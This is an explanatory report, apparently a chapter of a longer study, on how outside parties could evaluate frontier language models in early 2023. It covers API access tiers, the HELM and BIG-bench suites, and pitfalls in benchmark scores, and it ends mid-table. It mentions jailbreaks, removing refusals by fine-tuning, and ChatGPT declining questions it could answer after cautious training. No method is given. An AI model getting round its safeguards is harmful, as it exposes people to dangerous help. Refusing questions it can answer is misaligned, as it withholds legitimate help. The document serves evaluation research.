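# How outsiders could evaluate frontier AI models in early 2023

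## The models, the outsiders and the kinds of access in early 2023

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, such as a question, an instruction or half a document, and produces words that are likely to come next. By the spring of 2023 a few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, offered models that could write code, summarise contracts and answer professional exam questions. Evaluating such a model means testing it systematically and reporting what it can do, how it behaves and what harm it could help cause.

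The developers did most of this testing themselves. Outsiders, meaning anyone who evaluates a model without working for its developer (an academic, a non-profit organisation, a government), had much less access. The gap was widest for frontier models, the general-purpose models about as capable as the best that exist at the time. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) describes the usual arrangement for systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. People could use the model through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), a paid service that lets a program send text to a model and receive its output, but the company kept the code and weights private. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Companies withheld them partly for commercial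 reasons and partly because they feared misuse.

### How a language model answers a prompt

The text that a user sends to a model is the prompt. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), Google's announcement of its chatbot Bard, compares a language model to a "prediction engine" that picks one word at a time from the words likely to come next. The choice is partly random, because always picking the most probable word would make the responses dull.

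Strictly, the model works in tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. Bucknall and Trager give the example of "computation", which a model may split into "com", "put" and "ation", while a common word like "the" is probably one token. For every token in its vocabulary the model calculates a score, the logit, and a formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

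p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 1, the program picks the first token 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Drawing a token according to these probabilities is called sampling. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the token with the highest logit. After each choice, the program adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

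Evaluators often use the logarithm of these probabilities, the log-probability, because it can be added across tokens, whereas probabilities have to be multiplied. If the two tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the whole answer has a probability of 0.1 and a log-probability of about −2.3, the sum of the two tokens' log-probabilities. Testers with access to these numbers can see how close the model came to giving a different answer, which testers who see only text have to estimate by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

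Asking a chatbot the same question many times is sensible because a single exchange is weak evidence. OpenAI (2022) warned in the post that introduced ChatGPT that the chatbot was sensitive to small changes in wording and to repeated attempts at the same prompt. It could claim not to know the answer to one phrasing of a question, then answer a slight rephrasing correctly.

A base model is trained only to predict text. OpenAI explains in its announcement of GPT-4 that it trained the base model to predict the next word in documents, including correct and incorrect solutions to math problems and many contradictory opinions. A base model may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as an exam paper would, so getting an answer takes careful prompting.

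Public chatbots had gone through a further stage of training. For ChatGPT, OpenAI first hired people to write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and trained the model on these examples. Human trainers then ranked other responses, generated by the model, from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses. The company then adjusted the chatbot over several rounds so that its responses scored higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For GPT-4, OpenAI added a reward for refusing prohibited requests while still answering permitted ones.

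This second stage changes what a test measures. OpenAI reported that RLHF did not improve GPT-4's examination results but greatly improved its scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model can tell facts from appealing falsehoods. RLHF also damaged the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. It also taught the model to refuse some questions, which makes its ability harder to measure. OpenAI conceded that training ChatGPT to be more cautious caused it to decline questions that it could answer correctly. A separate filter also warned of or blocked some kinds of content, so a tester who met a blocked answer might have been testing the filter rather than the model.

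### What outsiders could reach, November 2022 to June 2023

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public as a free "research preview" on 30 November 2022 (Willison, 2025). Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) announced a $20-a-month subscription that offered access at busy times and faster responses. Both the free and paid versions were chat pages made for a person typing one message at a time.

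An API suits an evaluator far better because a program can send thousands of questions through it and store every answer. Fortune (2023) reported on 1 March that OpenAI had opened one for ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, the API's model, gpt-3.5-turbo, was the same one used in the ChatGPT product and cost $0.002 per thousand tokens. A modest test of this model therefore cost little.

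GPT-4 was harder to access. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*, dates its release to 14 March. ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use it immediately, up to a cap, but the API had a waiting list. OpenAI invited researchers studying AI alignment or the effects of AI on society to apply for subsidised access, and a notice on its developer forum promised priority to people who contributed tests to Evals, its open-source testing software. The waiting list lasted into July. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches its GPT-4 API into general availability* (2023) is dated 6 July, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, the API opened at that point only to existing customers with a record of successful payments. Throughout the first half of 2023, outsiders therefore needed OpenAI's approval to run automated tests on the strongest public model.

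Anthropic and Google also announced access to their models on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4. Anthropic offered the chatbot Claude, and a cheaper and faster version, Claude Instant, to customers who requested access (*Introducing Claude*, 2023). A few partner companies had already tested Claude for some months. Google's *PaLM API & MakerSuite* (Huffman and Woodward, 2023) announced an API for its PaLM models. Google first gave selected developers a model it described as efficient in size and capabilities, with other sizes to follow. Bard came a week later and ran on what Hsiao and Collins call a "lightweight" version of LaMDA, another Google model. Anyone testing Google's products that March was probably not testing its best model. In May, Google put the newer PaLM 2 behind the API and opened the API more widely (*PaLM API & MakerSuite moving into public preview*).

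| Date | Model or service | What outsiders could reach | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | Weights, free to download | EleutherAI |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | Weights, free to download under a licence that restricts some uses | BigScience |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Free chat page | OpenAI |
| 1 February 2023 | ChatGPT Plus | Chat page at $20 a month | OpenAI |
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Weights, for researchers whose applications Meta approved | Meta |
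| 1 March 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo | Paid API | OpenAI |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | Chat page for subscribers, with a cap; API by waiting list | OpenAI |
| 14 March 2023 | Claude, Claude Instant | Chat page and API, on request | Anthropic |
| 14 March 2023 | PaLM API | API for selected developers | Google |
| 21 March 2023 | Bard | Chat page, by sign-up, in the United States and United Kingdom | Google |
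| May 2023 | PaLM 2 | API in public preview | Google |

GPT-NeoX-20B, BLOOM and LLaMA are open-weight models, meaning that their developers let other people hold a copy of the weights. Meta meant to limit LLaMA to approved researchers, but its weights leaked online within about a week. Outsiders could inspect the internals of these models freely, but the models were less capable. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that for some projects the best downloadable models were "maybe borderline viable" and still significantly worse than the frontier. Another described a simple task in which the user tells the model to let x and y stand for certain words, then uses x and y in the rest of the conversation. GPT-4 had little trouble with this task, but large open models struggled, and the researcher doubted whether it was worth studying how they did a task they could barely do.

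In April 2023, Bucknall and Trager also collected 66 papers on AI safety published since 2020 and recorded how the researchers had accessed the models they studied. Of the 18 papers from academics, ten used open models, five used an API, two used a mixture and one used a model that the researchers or their institution had built. Of the 37 from private firms, 26 used the firm's own models. The sample began with the publications of five AI organisations and grew by adding papers that cited them, so it represents research close to those organisations better than academic work in general. Still, the split fits the pattern in the table, where academics could have full access to a weaker model or narrow access to a stronger one.

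### Black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

The usual names for these degrees of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies them to AI models and adds its own name for access to background information.

An evaluator with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. That is enough to give a model a thousand exam questions and grade the answers. A chat page and a basic API both count as black-box access, but an API lets the evaluator automate the work.

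Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of the output tokens. On a multiple-choice question, a grey-box evaluator can see the probability the model gave each option, instead of only the letter it printed. The amount of internal information varies with what the developer chooses to show.

White-box access means full access to a model's weights, its internal activity as it processes a prompt, and its gradients, which show how a small change in the weights or the input would change the result. The evaluator can also train the finished model further. Doing this with a small, chosen set of examples is called fine-tuning. An evaluator might fine-tune a model on a few hundred suitable examples to remove its refusals, then test what it can do without them.

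Outside-the-box access gives an evaluator information about how the developer built and deployed the model, including the training data, the methods and the results of internal tests. An evaluator who has the training data can search it for a test's questions to find out whether the model was trained on them. Casper and colleagues treat this kind of access as separate from white-box access, rather than a further step beyond it. Having all of a model's weights does not let an evaluator inspect its data, and a developer could show an auditor all its records without sharing any weights.

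The commercial services of early 2023 do not fit the scheme perfectly. In July, OpenAI was still working on offering log-probabilities for its chat models and fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so access to those models was black-box. Its older GPT-3 models were more open, and customers could fine-tune some of them through the API without seeing the weights. Bucknall and Trager's finer scheme describes a commercial API better because it treats sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting and modifying a model as separate permissions. As for outside-the-box access, OpenAI disclosed little more about the training data in its GPT-4 announcement than that it came from public sources, such as the internet, and licensed ones.

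### Four things a government might want to know

In 2023, a government might have wanted to know how capable a model was, how it behaved in ordinary use, how it behaved when someone attacked it, or whether it could enable severe harm. These questions call for different tests. The GPT-4 announcement touches on all four.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a fixed scoring rule, are well suited to measuring capability. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. Outsiders could get comparable evidence from public suites such as HELM and BIG-bench, or by writing new questions and sending them through an API. Contamination, where a model has seen test items during training, can inflate scores. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the exam problems in training.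 It believed the scores were representative, but outsiders could not check this. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to bring it out. Getting a model to show the most it can do, through better prompts, tools or fine-tuning, is called elicitation.

To test how a model behaves in ordinary use, an evaluator needs prompts like those people really send, and counts how often the output is false, biased or needlessly unhelpful. Evaluators can run original tests through an API or use the parts of benchmark suites that measure bias or offensive language. OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and that it handled sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, in line with company policy 29% more often. Both figures are relative to GPT-3.5, so a reader can't work out how often GPT-4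 went wrong without knowing the older model's rates. An outsider could calculate an absolute rate, but would have to guess at the mix of prompts, since only the developer had records of what its users typed.

Red teaming tests how a model behaves under attack by deliberately searching for inputs that make it behave badly. An input that gets around a model's refusals is called a jailbreak, and OpenAI admitted that jailbreaks for GPT-4 existed on the day of its release. A single working jailbreak proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, but testers who find none in a week have not shown that none exists, because they might find one with more time, or other testers might.

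Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could enable severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a weapon or by breaking into computer systems. Alignment evaluations, a related kind of test, examine whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts in fields including cybersecurity, biological risk and international security to test it, reasoning that some risks take expertise to judge. These experts used red teaming to examine what the model could do. Purpose-built tests were less advanced. OpenAI wrote in March 2023 that it was working with external researchers to build evaluations for dangerous capabilities that might emerge in future systems.

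It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. That is a good result for ordinary use, but a red team would still have to test whether a persistent user could get the explanation by rewording the request. If the red team succeeds, a chemist must judge whether the explanation is correct and whether it adds anything to what is available in a library. If the red team fails, someone with the means to fine-tune the model may still be able to extract the knowledge.

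In the first half of 2023, a government could attempt some of this work on the same terms as any other customer. Which of these methods could it have adopted, given what they cost and how well they worked? What could anyone using them not see with API access alone?

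## Running the academic benchmark suites HELM and BIG-bench

In early 2023, outsiders could test a model using the many thousands of questions that academics had already published in benchmark suites, which combine test items with software that sends them to a model and scores the replies. Two suites from 2022 stood out for their breadth. BIG-bench came out first, with 204 tasks from more than 450 authors. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, from Stanford University, that November.

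HELM's designers listed what they would ideally measure, then chose tests to cover part of the list. BIG-bench's organisers let anyone submit a task and did limited vetting of the submissions. Anthropic, which had tried both suites, calls HELM's design "top-down" and BIG-bench's "bottom-up" in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023). The design affected how much work a suite took to run and how easy its scores were to interpret.

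Liang and colleagues designed HELM to make models comparable. They looked up which tests other researchers had used on more than 40 language models and found very little overlap. On average, the models in their study had published results on 17.9% of the tests that became HELM's core. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common. Even when two papers used the same dataset, one might report the score of a model fine-tuned for the task and the other the score of one that had only been prompted.

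### How HELM turns a use of a model into a test

HELM's basic unit is the scenario, a use of a language model defined by its task, domain and language. The domain covers the kind of text, who wrote it (or whom it is about) and when it was written. Answering questions about present-day doctors' notes in English would be one scenario, and spotting abusive Arabic tweets from Egypt would be another.

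The Stanford researchers drew their list of tasks from the subject areas of ACL 2022, a large conference on language processing. They dropped tasks that English text-only models could not sensibly do, such as translation and describing images. They kept the remaining tasks that ordinary users would meet directly, then looked for existing datasets. This gave them 16 core scenarios.

| Task | Core scenarios | What the model has to do |
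|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 9 | Answer questions drawn from web searches, stories, conversations and exams |
| Information retrieval | 2 | Judge whether a passage answers a search query, so that a program can rank the passages |
| Summarisation | 2 | Summarise news articles |
| Sentiment analysis | 1 | Decide whether a film review is positive or negative |
| Toxicity detection | 1 | Decide whether an online comment is toxic |
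| Other text classification | 1 | Label texts in 11 practical tasks, such as sorting bank customers' queries |

Because HELM's designers started from a list, they could also see what they had left out. All the core scenarios are in English. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that they had no clinical or educational data, and they left chatbot conversation to separate work. A health ministry would have learned little from HELM about how well a model handles hospital letters.

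Each scenario then needs a prompt. HELM uses few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the question to be answered. In a multiple-choice test on anatomy, the prompt first states that multiple-choice questions about anatomy follow. It then gives five questions, each with its options and the letter of the correct one. The new question comes last, and the prompt ends with the word "Answer:". The software sets the temperature to 0, limits the model to one token and reads off the letter. For news summaries, it sets the temperature to 0.3 and allows up to 128 tokens.

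Every question in a scenario comes with the same five examples, or fewer if five do not fit. Because the choice of examples can change the score, the researchers repeated the tests with three different sets. They capped the number of test items, typically at 1,000 per scenario.

The HELM researchers gave every model the same plain prompts. They wanted to see how a model responds to the way people might naturally write to it, and accepted that more elaborate prompting, such as having the model reason step by step, would probably have raised some scores. A HELM score is therefore a poor guide to the most a model can do. It is better suited to comparing models under the same conditions, although the layout of a question can still favour one model over another.

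For its full set of measurements, the software needs log-probabilities as well as text, but not access to a model's internals. This is grey-box access in the terms used above. The chat models of early 2023 did not supply log-probabilities, so a tester could not have taken some of the measurements on them.

### What HELM measures besides accuracy

Most earlier suites reported one number per test, usually accuracy. To decide what else to measure, the Stanford researchers collected about 30 properties that AI conferences list among their topics. They discarded any that required knowledge of how a model was built, what larger system it belonged to or what went on inside it, which ruled out privacy, security and interpretability. The seven categories that remained were accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The researchers measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs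 of core scenario and category. Some pairs make no sense, such as toxicity on a multiple-choice test, where the model only picks a letter.

For calibration, HELM uses the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The software sorts the answers by the probability that the model gave them and divides them into ten bins of equal size. It then calculates:

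ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The sum runs over the bins. N is the total number of answers, n(b) is the number in bin b, acc(b) is the share of those that are correct, and conf(b) is their average probability.

For example, ten answers might be split equally between two bins. In the first, the model gave its answers an average probability of 0.9, but only three of the five are right, so the gap is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. In the second, the average probability is 0.5 and two of the five are right, so the gap is 0.1. Each bin holds half the answers, so the error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2. A perfectly calibrated model would have an error of 0. The measure matters to anyone who plans to let a model handle the cases where it gives its answer a high probability and pass the rest to a person. For the same reason, the researchers also calculated accuracy on only the 10% of answers to which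 a model gave the highest probabilities.

Robustness is about whether a model copes with untidy input. The software makes altered copies of each question, with common misspellings or changed capitals for instance, and counts the model's worst result:

Robust accuracy = (1/N) Σ min s(i, v)

Here s(i, v) is the score on version v of question i, the minimum is over all versions of that question, and the sum runs over the N questions. Suppose a model answers four questions correctly as written, but gets the second wrong when it contains misspellings and the third wrong when its capitalization is changed. The model scores 100% on the originals and 75% on each altered set, but its robust accuracy is 50%, because it answers only two of the four questions correctly in every version.

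These edits leave the right answer unchanged. For two scenarios, the researchers could also use examples that people had rewritten to change the right answer. A model that gives the same answer after such a rewrite has probably relied on something irrelevant in the text.

The fairness measure uses the same worst-case calculation with different edits. The software rewrites questions from standard American English into African American English, or swaps terms associated with a race or gender. Where a dataset records which group a text comes from or mentions, the researchers also compared accuracy between groups.

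HELM measures bias in the text a model produces, rather than by whether its answers are right. One measure counts how often words for men and women appear. If male terms appear five times and female terms twice, their shares are 5/7 and 2/7. Each is 0.214 away from an even split, so the bias score is 0.214. To measure toxicity, the software passes the model's output to Perspective API, an automatic classifier of abusive language, and reports the share that the classifier flags. Liang and colleagues chose this classifier over newer ones because other researchers had documented its faults.

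Efficiency was the hardest metric to measure from outside, because a commercial API's response time depends on the company's hardware and on how many other customers are using it. The researchers estimated how long each model would take on its provider's hardware without delays caused by other customers. For models with a published design, they also estimated the time on standard hardware.

### Disinformation, memorisation and the other targeted tests

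Another 26 scenarios test particular skills and risks: linguistic understanding, knowledge, reasoning, memorisation of copyrighted text, disinformation, bias and toxicity. With the core scenarios, this makes 42, half of which were new to mainstream language model evaluation.

To test whether models could generate disinformation, the researchers wrote 87 claims about COVID-19 and climate change, such as that the virus was man-made, and had models generate headlines supporting them. They also used 11 prompts from earlier research to generate divisive social media posts, including posts pressing a religious group to vote a certain way or not to vote at all. Because no automatic measure existed for how well such text would work, they paid crowdworkers $5.50 per task to rate the output of six models, with three people rating each item.

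Crowdworkers found the headlines convincing, giving OpenAI's text-davinci-002 an average of 4.2 out of 5 for supporting the claim and 4.4 for looking like real news. The posts were less successful. On a scale from −1 to 1, the six models averaged between −0.06 and 0.36 for addressing the intended audience. The crowdworkers were not experts on disinformation and may have been too generous. But a real propagandist could fine-tune a model or spend longer on the prompts, so Liang and colleagues advised reading the results as a lower bound on the risk.

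The memorisation test gives a model the start of a passage and measures how much of the rest it reproduces. The prompts came from 1,000 randomly chosen books, 20 bestsellers and 2,000 functions from the source code of the Linux operating system. Most models reproduced nothing, and none reliably continued the random books. But OpenAI's davinci and Anthropic's model repeated substantial parts of the opening pages of several Harry Potter novels. The researchers could afford only one attempt per prompt, so they may have missed text that a model would have reproduced with more attempts.

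None of these tests involves trying to break the models' safeguards. The Stanford researchers considered red teaming very relevant but too hard to do at their scale, and they left out automated attacks because these need many queries that adapt to the model's replies. A government could learn a good deal from HELM about capability and ordinary behaviour. HELM covered little misuse beyond disinformation, and it did not cover weapons or hacking.

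### What it cost to test 30 models

The HELM study covered 30 models from 12 organisations. It took 4,939 runs, each of one model on one scenario, and used 17,431,479 queries and about 12.2 billion tokens, an average of about 3,529 queries per run and 698 tokens per query. The queries are long because most include solved examples. There are many of them partly because the study also tests altered copies of questions, and partly because in information retrieval the model judges each passage separately, so a single search can take 30 queries or more.

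Liang and colleagues report that the commercial APIs cost $38,001, which they covered with credits donated by the companies. Their figures for individual models add up to $43,230, but they list the same $1,743 charge for each of Cohere's four models, and counting it once gives $38,001. The open-weight models needed about 19,500 hours of computing on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large models.

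| Model | Developer | Tokens | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Jumbo v1 | AI21 Labs | 327 million | $10,926 |
| text-davinci-002 | OpenAI | 467 million | $9,337 |
| Cohere xlarge | Cohere | 398 million | $1,743 |
| ada | OpenAI | 423 million | $169 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 581 million | 4,200 GPU hours |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 599 million | 540 GPU hours |
| Anthropic-LM v4-s3 | Anthropic | 768 million | Paid by the developer |

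The price depended far more on the model than on the amount of testing. OpenAI's strongest text model cost about 2 cents per thousand tokens, 50 times as much as ada, its smallest. Prices were falling quickly. The 467 million tokens run through text-davinci-002 would have cost about $930 at the rate OpenAI set for gpt-3.5-turbo in March 2023.

The fees don't include labor. HELM's paper has 50 authors, who spent time choosing datasets, writing code and checking results. A government could have reused that work for free, but it would still have needed engineers to run the software and people who understood the measurements.

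### Which models led, and which HELM could not test

Ten of the 30 models tested in HELM had downloadable weights, and 17 were available through an API. The other three, Anthropic-LM v4-s3 and two sizes of Microsoft and NVIDIA's TNLG v2, were private, and the researchers could test them only because the developers agreed. They could not get access to Google's PaLM and LaMDA or to DeepMind's Gopher and RETRO. Liang and colleagues expected some of the missing models to be quite accurate, so the top model in their ranking may not have been the best in existence.

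OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model, beating a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen core scenario more than 90% of the time. TNLG v2, with 530 billion parameters (weights), came second, and Anthropic's model, with 52 billion, came third. Unlike TNLG v2, the OpenAI and Anthropic models had gone through instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The researchers took these results as a sign that instruction tuning could do more than size to improve accuracy.

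The evidence for that is only suggestive, because it comes from just two companies' instruction-tuned models, which differed from the others in more than their tuning. OpenAI had not disclosed text-davinci-002's size or training data. Size clearly mattered too, since every model that won well over half of its comparisons had at least 50 billion parameters. But YaLM, with 100 billion, won fewer than a quarter, perhaps because much of its training text was in Russian.

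A model with a high overall ranking could still fail badly at a particular task, so the ranking could mislead someone choosing a model for that task. One of the practical classification tasks was to decide which papers to include in a systematic review. Text-davinci-002 was right 40.8% of the time, while several models that ranked lower overall reached 97.5%.

On 14 of the 16 core scenarios, the most accurate model was one whose weights were not public. GLM, an open model from Tsinghua University, came first on the other two, the film reviews and the practical classification tasks. Where a closed model won, the best open model was usually within about five points, but it fell further behind on information retrieval and on questions that demand a lot of knowledge. On TruthfulQA, which tests models on appealing falsehoods, text-davinci-002 scored 62.0% and the runner-up, Anthropic's model,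 scored 36.2%. Outsiders therefore could not use the models that were easiest to inspect as substitutes for the leading ones on such tasks.

More accurate models were generally also more robust and fairer, so the additional measurements were useful mainly where they disagreed with accuracy. TNLG v2 had the third-highest accuracy on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, but its score fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the software altered the wording. Hand-written changes could lower scores even more than automatic ones. GPT-J, a small open model, scored 55% on a set of yes-or-no questions, but only 3.6% when it also had to answer the rewritten versions correctly.

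The relationship between accuracy and calibration varied by test. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the two most accurate models both scored above 81% but had high calibration errors of 0.286 and 0.341. On OpenBookQA, another test of common sense, more accurate models tended to be better calibrated.

Several results are relevant to public services. Every model was worse at predicting tweets in African American English than in White American English. On toxicity detection, which some platforms already automate, most models did barely better than chance. text-davinci-002 scored highest, at 66.8%, but its score fell to 46.3% when the fairness edits changed the wording. The models rarely produced toxic text in the core scenarios, but several did so in at least 10% of cases when the prompt was toxic.

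BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, includes questions where the text does not say which of two people did something, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The researchers found that the three most accurate models on BBQ were the only ones whose errors on these questions leaned towards common social prejudices.

For summaries, however, the automatic measures mostly failed to reflect differences in quality that the researchers could see by reading the output.

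These results covered models available in 2022. The 30 models in the original HELM study did not include ChatGPT or GPT-4, so a government reading the study in April 2023 would have learned how to test those systems but not how they performed.

### BIG-bench and its hard subset

BIG-bench let its contributors choose their subjects, so its 204 tasks range widely, from science to social reasoning. Most are files in JSON, a text format for structured data, that list questions and acceptable answers. The others are small programs that can exchange several messages with a model, choosing the next one based on the model's last reply. The organisers also had people attempt tasks so readers could compare a model with an average or an excellent human. They selected 24 of the JSON tasks as BIG-bench Lite for anyone without the resources to run the whole collection.

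BIG-Bench Hard came out four months after the full collection. It contains 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater in earlier tests. It includes only questions that a program can mark with a few simple rules, which excludes essays and conversations. It was far easier to run than the full collection and concentrated on what models could not yet do.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, says that BIG-Bench Hard became the usual test of general reasoning, but identifies several weaknesses in it. Eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers, and another five have at most five. A model that guessed on those 13 tasks and got everything else wrong would still average about 22% across the whole set. Some tasks also have shortcuts. In one, the model has to name the shape that a set of drawing commands produces,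 and the answer is a triangle whenever there are three commands for a straight line. The questions are also short, about 700 characters on average, whereas many real problems involve long documents.

### What happened when Anthropic tried both

Anthropic needed considerable engineering effort just to install BIG-bench on its own systems. Running all 204 tasks in a reasonable time was difficult, and speeding up the software would have meant rewriting it. Some tasks contained bugs, including a shortened version of BBQ. Anthropic then had to implement the full BBQ test itself, which took one of its best engineers a week.

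Anthropic would also have had to interpret 204 scores. To find out which tasks were important and representative, it would have had to run them all, check the results and analyse the output at length. It considered this a substantial research project in itself and dropped BIG-bench. BIG-Bench Hard would have reduced the work, but it did not exist when Anthropic began.

A company with its own models, computers and specialist engineers found BIG-bench unwieldy, so a small government team would probably have struggled more. Such a team could have avoided installing BIG-bench separately, because Liang and colleagues had built its tasks into HELM's software, but it would still have had to decide which tasks mattered.

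HELM was much less work for Anthropic, which gave the Stanford team access to its API. The team ran the tests and interpreted the results. But HELM's prompts did not use the format Anthropic had trained Claude on, which labels what the human and the assistant say. Without those labels, Claude sometimes gave uncharacteristic replies. HELM's developers left them out because they wanted to prompt every model in the same way. Anthropic thought the published results gave a misleading picture of Claude.

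The objection is reasonable, although a developer has an interest in arguing that a test understates its model's ability, and Anthropic did not publish scores for Claude using the company's own layout. Liang and colleagues had made a similar point about their own study, in which they gave five examples to T0++, a model designed to work without any. They suggested that developers state how others should test their models.

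Using each developer's preferred prompt layout would create a different problem, because companies could tune the test conditions to their advantage. The better choice of layout depends on the purpose. A uniform prompt can help someone choose a model for staff who will type ordinary requests, provided it resembles the way the product formats those requests. Someone who needs to know the most a model can do should use whatever layout works best for that model. A careful tester could run the benchmark both ways and report the difference.

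Anthropic also found that HELM could take months to produce results for a new model. The company attributed the delay to staff shortages on both sides and to HELM being a volunteer effort led by a university. This was a serious drawback in the first half of 2023. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, so a ranking could go out of date while the tests were still running. A government could have avoided the wait by running the open-source code itself, but its own staff would have had to do the engineering.

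### Lighter tools for running tests

Outsiders who wanted to test two open models on a few datasets often needed only the Language Model Evaluation Harness, not a full suite. This program, maintained by EleutherAI, the non-profit group behind GPT-NeoX-20B, gathers many existing datasets behind one interface. Each dataset comes with a standard way of posing the question and usually a single measure, such as accuracy. Liang and colleagues contrasted this with their own approach in HELM, which takes several measurements on each scenario.

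Evals, which OpenAI published alongside GPT-4, was software designed for creating new tests. A tester could write questions with acceptable answers, and the program would put them to OpenAI's models and mark the replies. Contributors shared their tests in a public collection, which made it easy for others to repeat them but also exposed the questions to OpenAI, whose models they were meant to examine, and to anyone gathering text to train the next model.

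Tools like these save a tester from writing code to send questions and collect answers. The tester still has to judge whether the questions are good, and choosing and checking tests had taken much of the Stanford team's effort.

### What became of the suites

The Stanford group behind HELM had planned to keep updating it, and the name now covers a family of tests. The group released HELM Lite, a shorter suite focused on capability, in December 2023, HELM Safety in November 2024, and HELM Capabilities in March 2025. The original 16 scenarios matter less today than the practice of running many models under the same conditions and publishing every prompt and reply.

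By early 2025, BIG-Bench Hard was too easy to be a useful test of the best models. They scored above 90% on it, and developers had stopped including it in their reports. This was always likely, because its creators had chosen tasks that the models of 2022 did badly on, and later models could learn to do them.

Kazemi and colleagues responded in February 2025 by replacing each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that requires similar skills. For example, the old word-sorting task became one in which the model must sort words using an alphabet with two letters swapped. Each new task has 200 questions, except one that has 120.

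To make sure the new questions were hard enough, the researchers tried them on two of Google's Gemini models and revised or replaced each task until both models scored below 70%. Making questions longer did not always work. One original task was to decide whether a short logical expression, such as "(not True) or False", is true. The researchers first wrote much longer expressions, but the model still got them right by treating each one as a line of Python code and evaluating it. They then replaced parts of the expressions with statements in words and mathematics, which the model had to judge before it could do the logic.

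When BIG-Bench Extra Hard was released, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% on it, and the best model specialised in reasoning scored 44.8%. These figures are harmonic means, which weak results pull down sharply. A model that scores 10% on one task and 90% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. Kazemi and colleagues also reported higher figures, 23.9% and 54.2%, without naming the type of average. All of these scores are for models from early 2025. Because the researchers tuned the tasks against two Gemini models, those two may score lower than a rival of equal ability.

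## Judging what a benchmark score showed

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports MMLU scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 and 70.0% for GPT-3.5. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from mathematics to law. Developers often quoted it because it summarizes performance across many subjects in a single figure. To rely on such a figure, an outsider had to know how the developer had prompted the model, whether the questions had appeared in its training data, and whether correct answers showed the ability that the test was named for.

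Outsiders also had to check which version of a model had produced a score. OpenAI ran MMLU and the other academic benchmarks on GPT-4's base model, while its customers used the version that had gone through RLHF. On the multiple-choice parts of school and professional exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%, but the gap was sometimes larger on individual exams. In microeconomics, the base model scored 90.0% and the RLHF version 76.7%, a difference of four questions out of 30.

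A developer's table could also compare models tested with different methods. On GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, OpenAI reported 92.0% for GPT-4 and 57.1% for GPT-3.5. It prompted GPT-4 to reason step by step before answering, but listed no such prompting for GPT-3.5. Some of the 35-point gap may therefore come from the difference in prompting.

### How the layout of a question changed the score

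Anthropic found that formatting changes to MMLU, such as relabelling the options from (A) to (1) or adding a space before each answer, could shift a model's accuracy by about 5%. Neither change affects the knowledge needed to answer the questions, so a gap of that size between two models in different papers might come only from formatting.

Liang and colleagues saw much larger swings in the HELM study. They tested OPT-175B, an open model from Meta, on HellaSwag, where the model has to choose the most sensible ending for a short text. OPT scored 79.1% when the software put each ending in a separate prompt and compared the probabilities. It scored 30.2%, a little better than guessing, when the software listed all four endings in one prompt and asked for a letter. The separate prompts resemble a base model's training, which consists of judging how likely a piece of text is. The combined prompt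 also requires the model to connect an ending with a letter.

Testers could not solve this by always using separate prompts, because the best layout depended on the model. The results for OpenBookQA, another multiple-choice test, show the problem:

| How the software posed the question | OPT-175B | Anthropic-LM v4-s3 |
|---|---|---|
| Each option in its own prompt | 44.6% | 44.4% |
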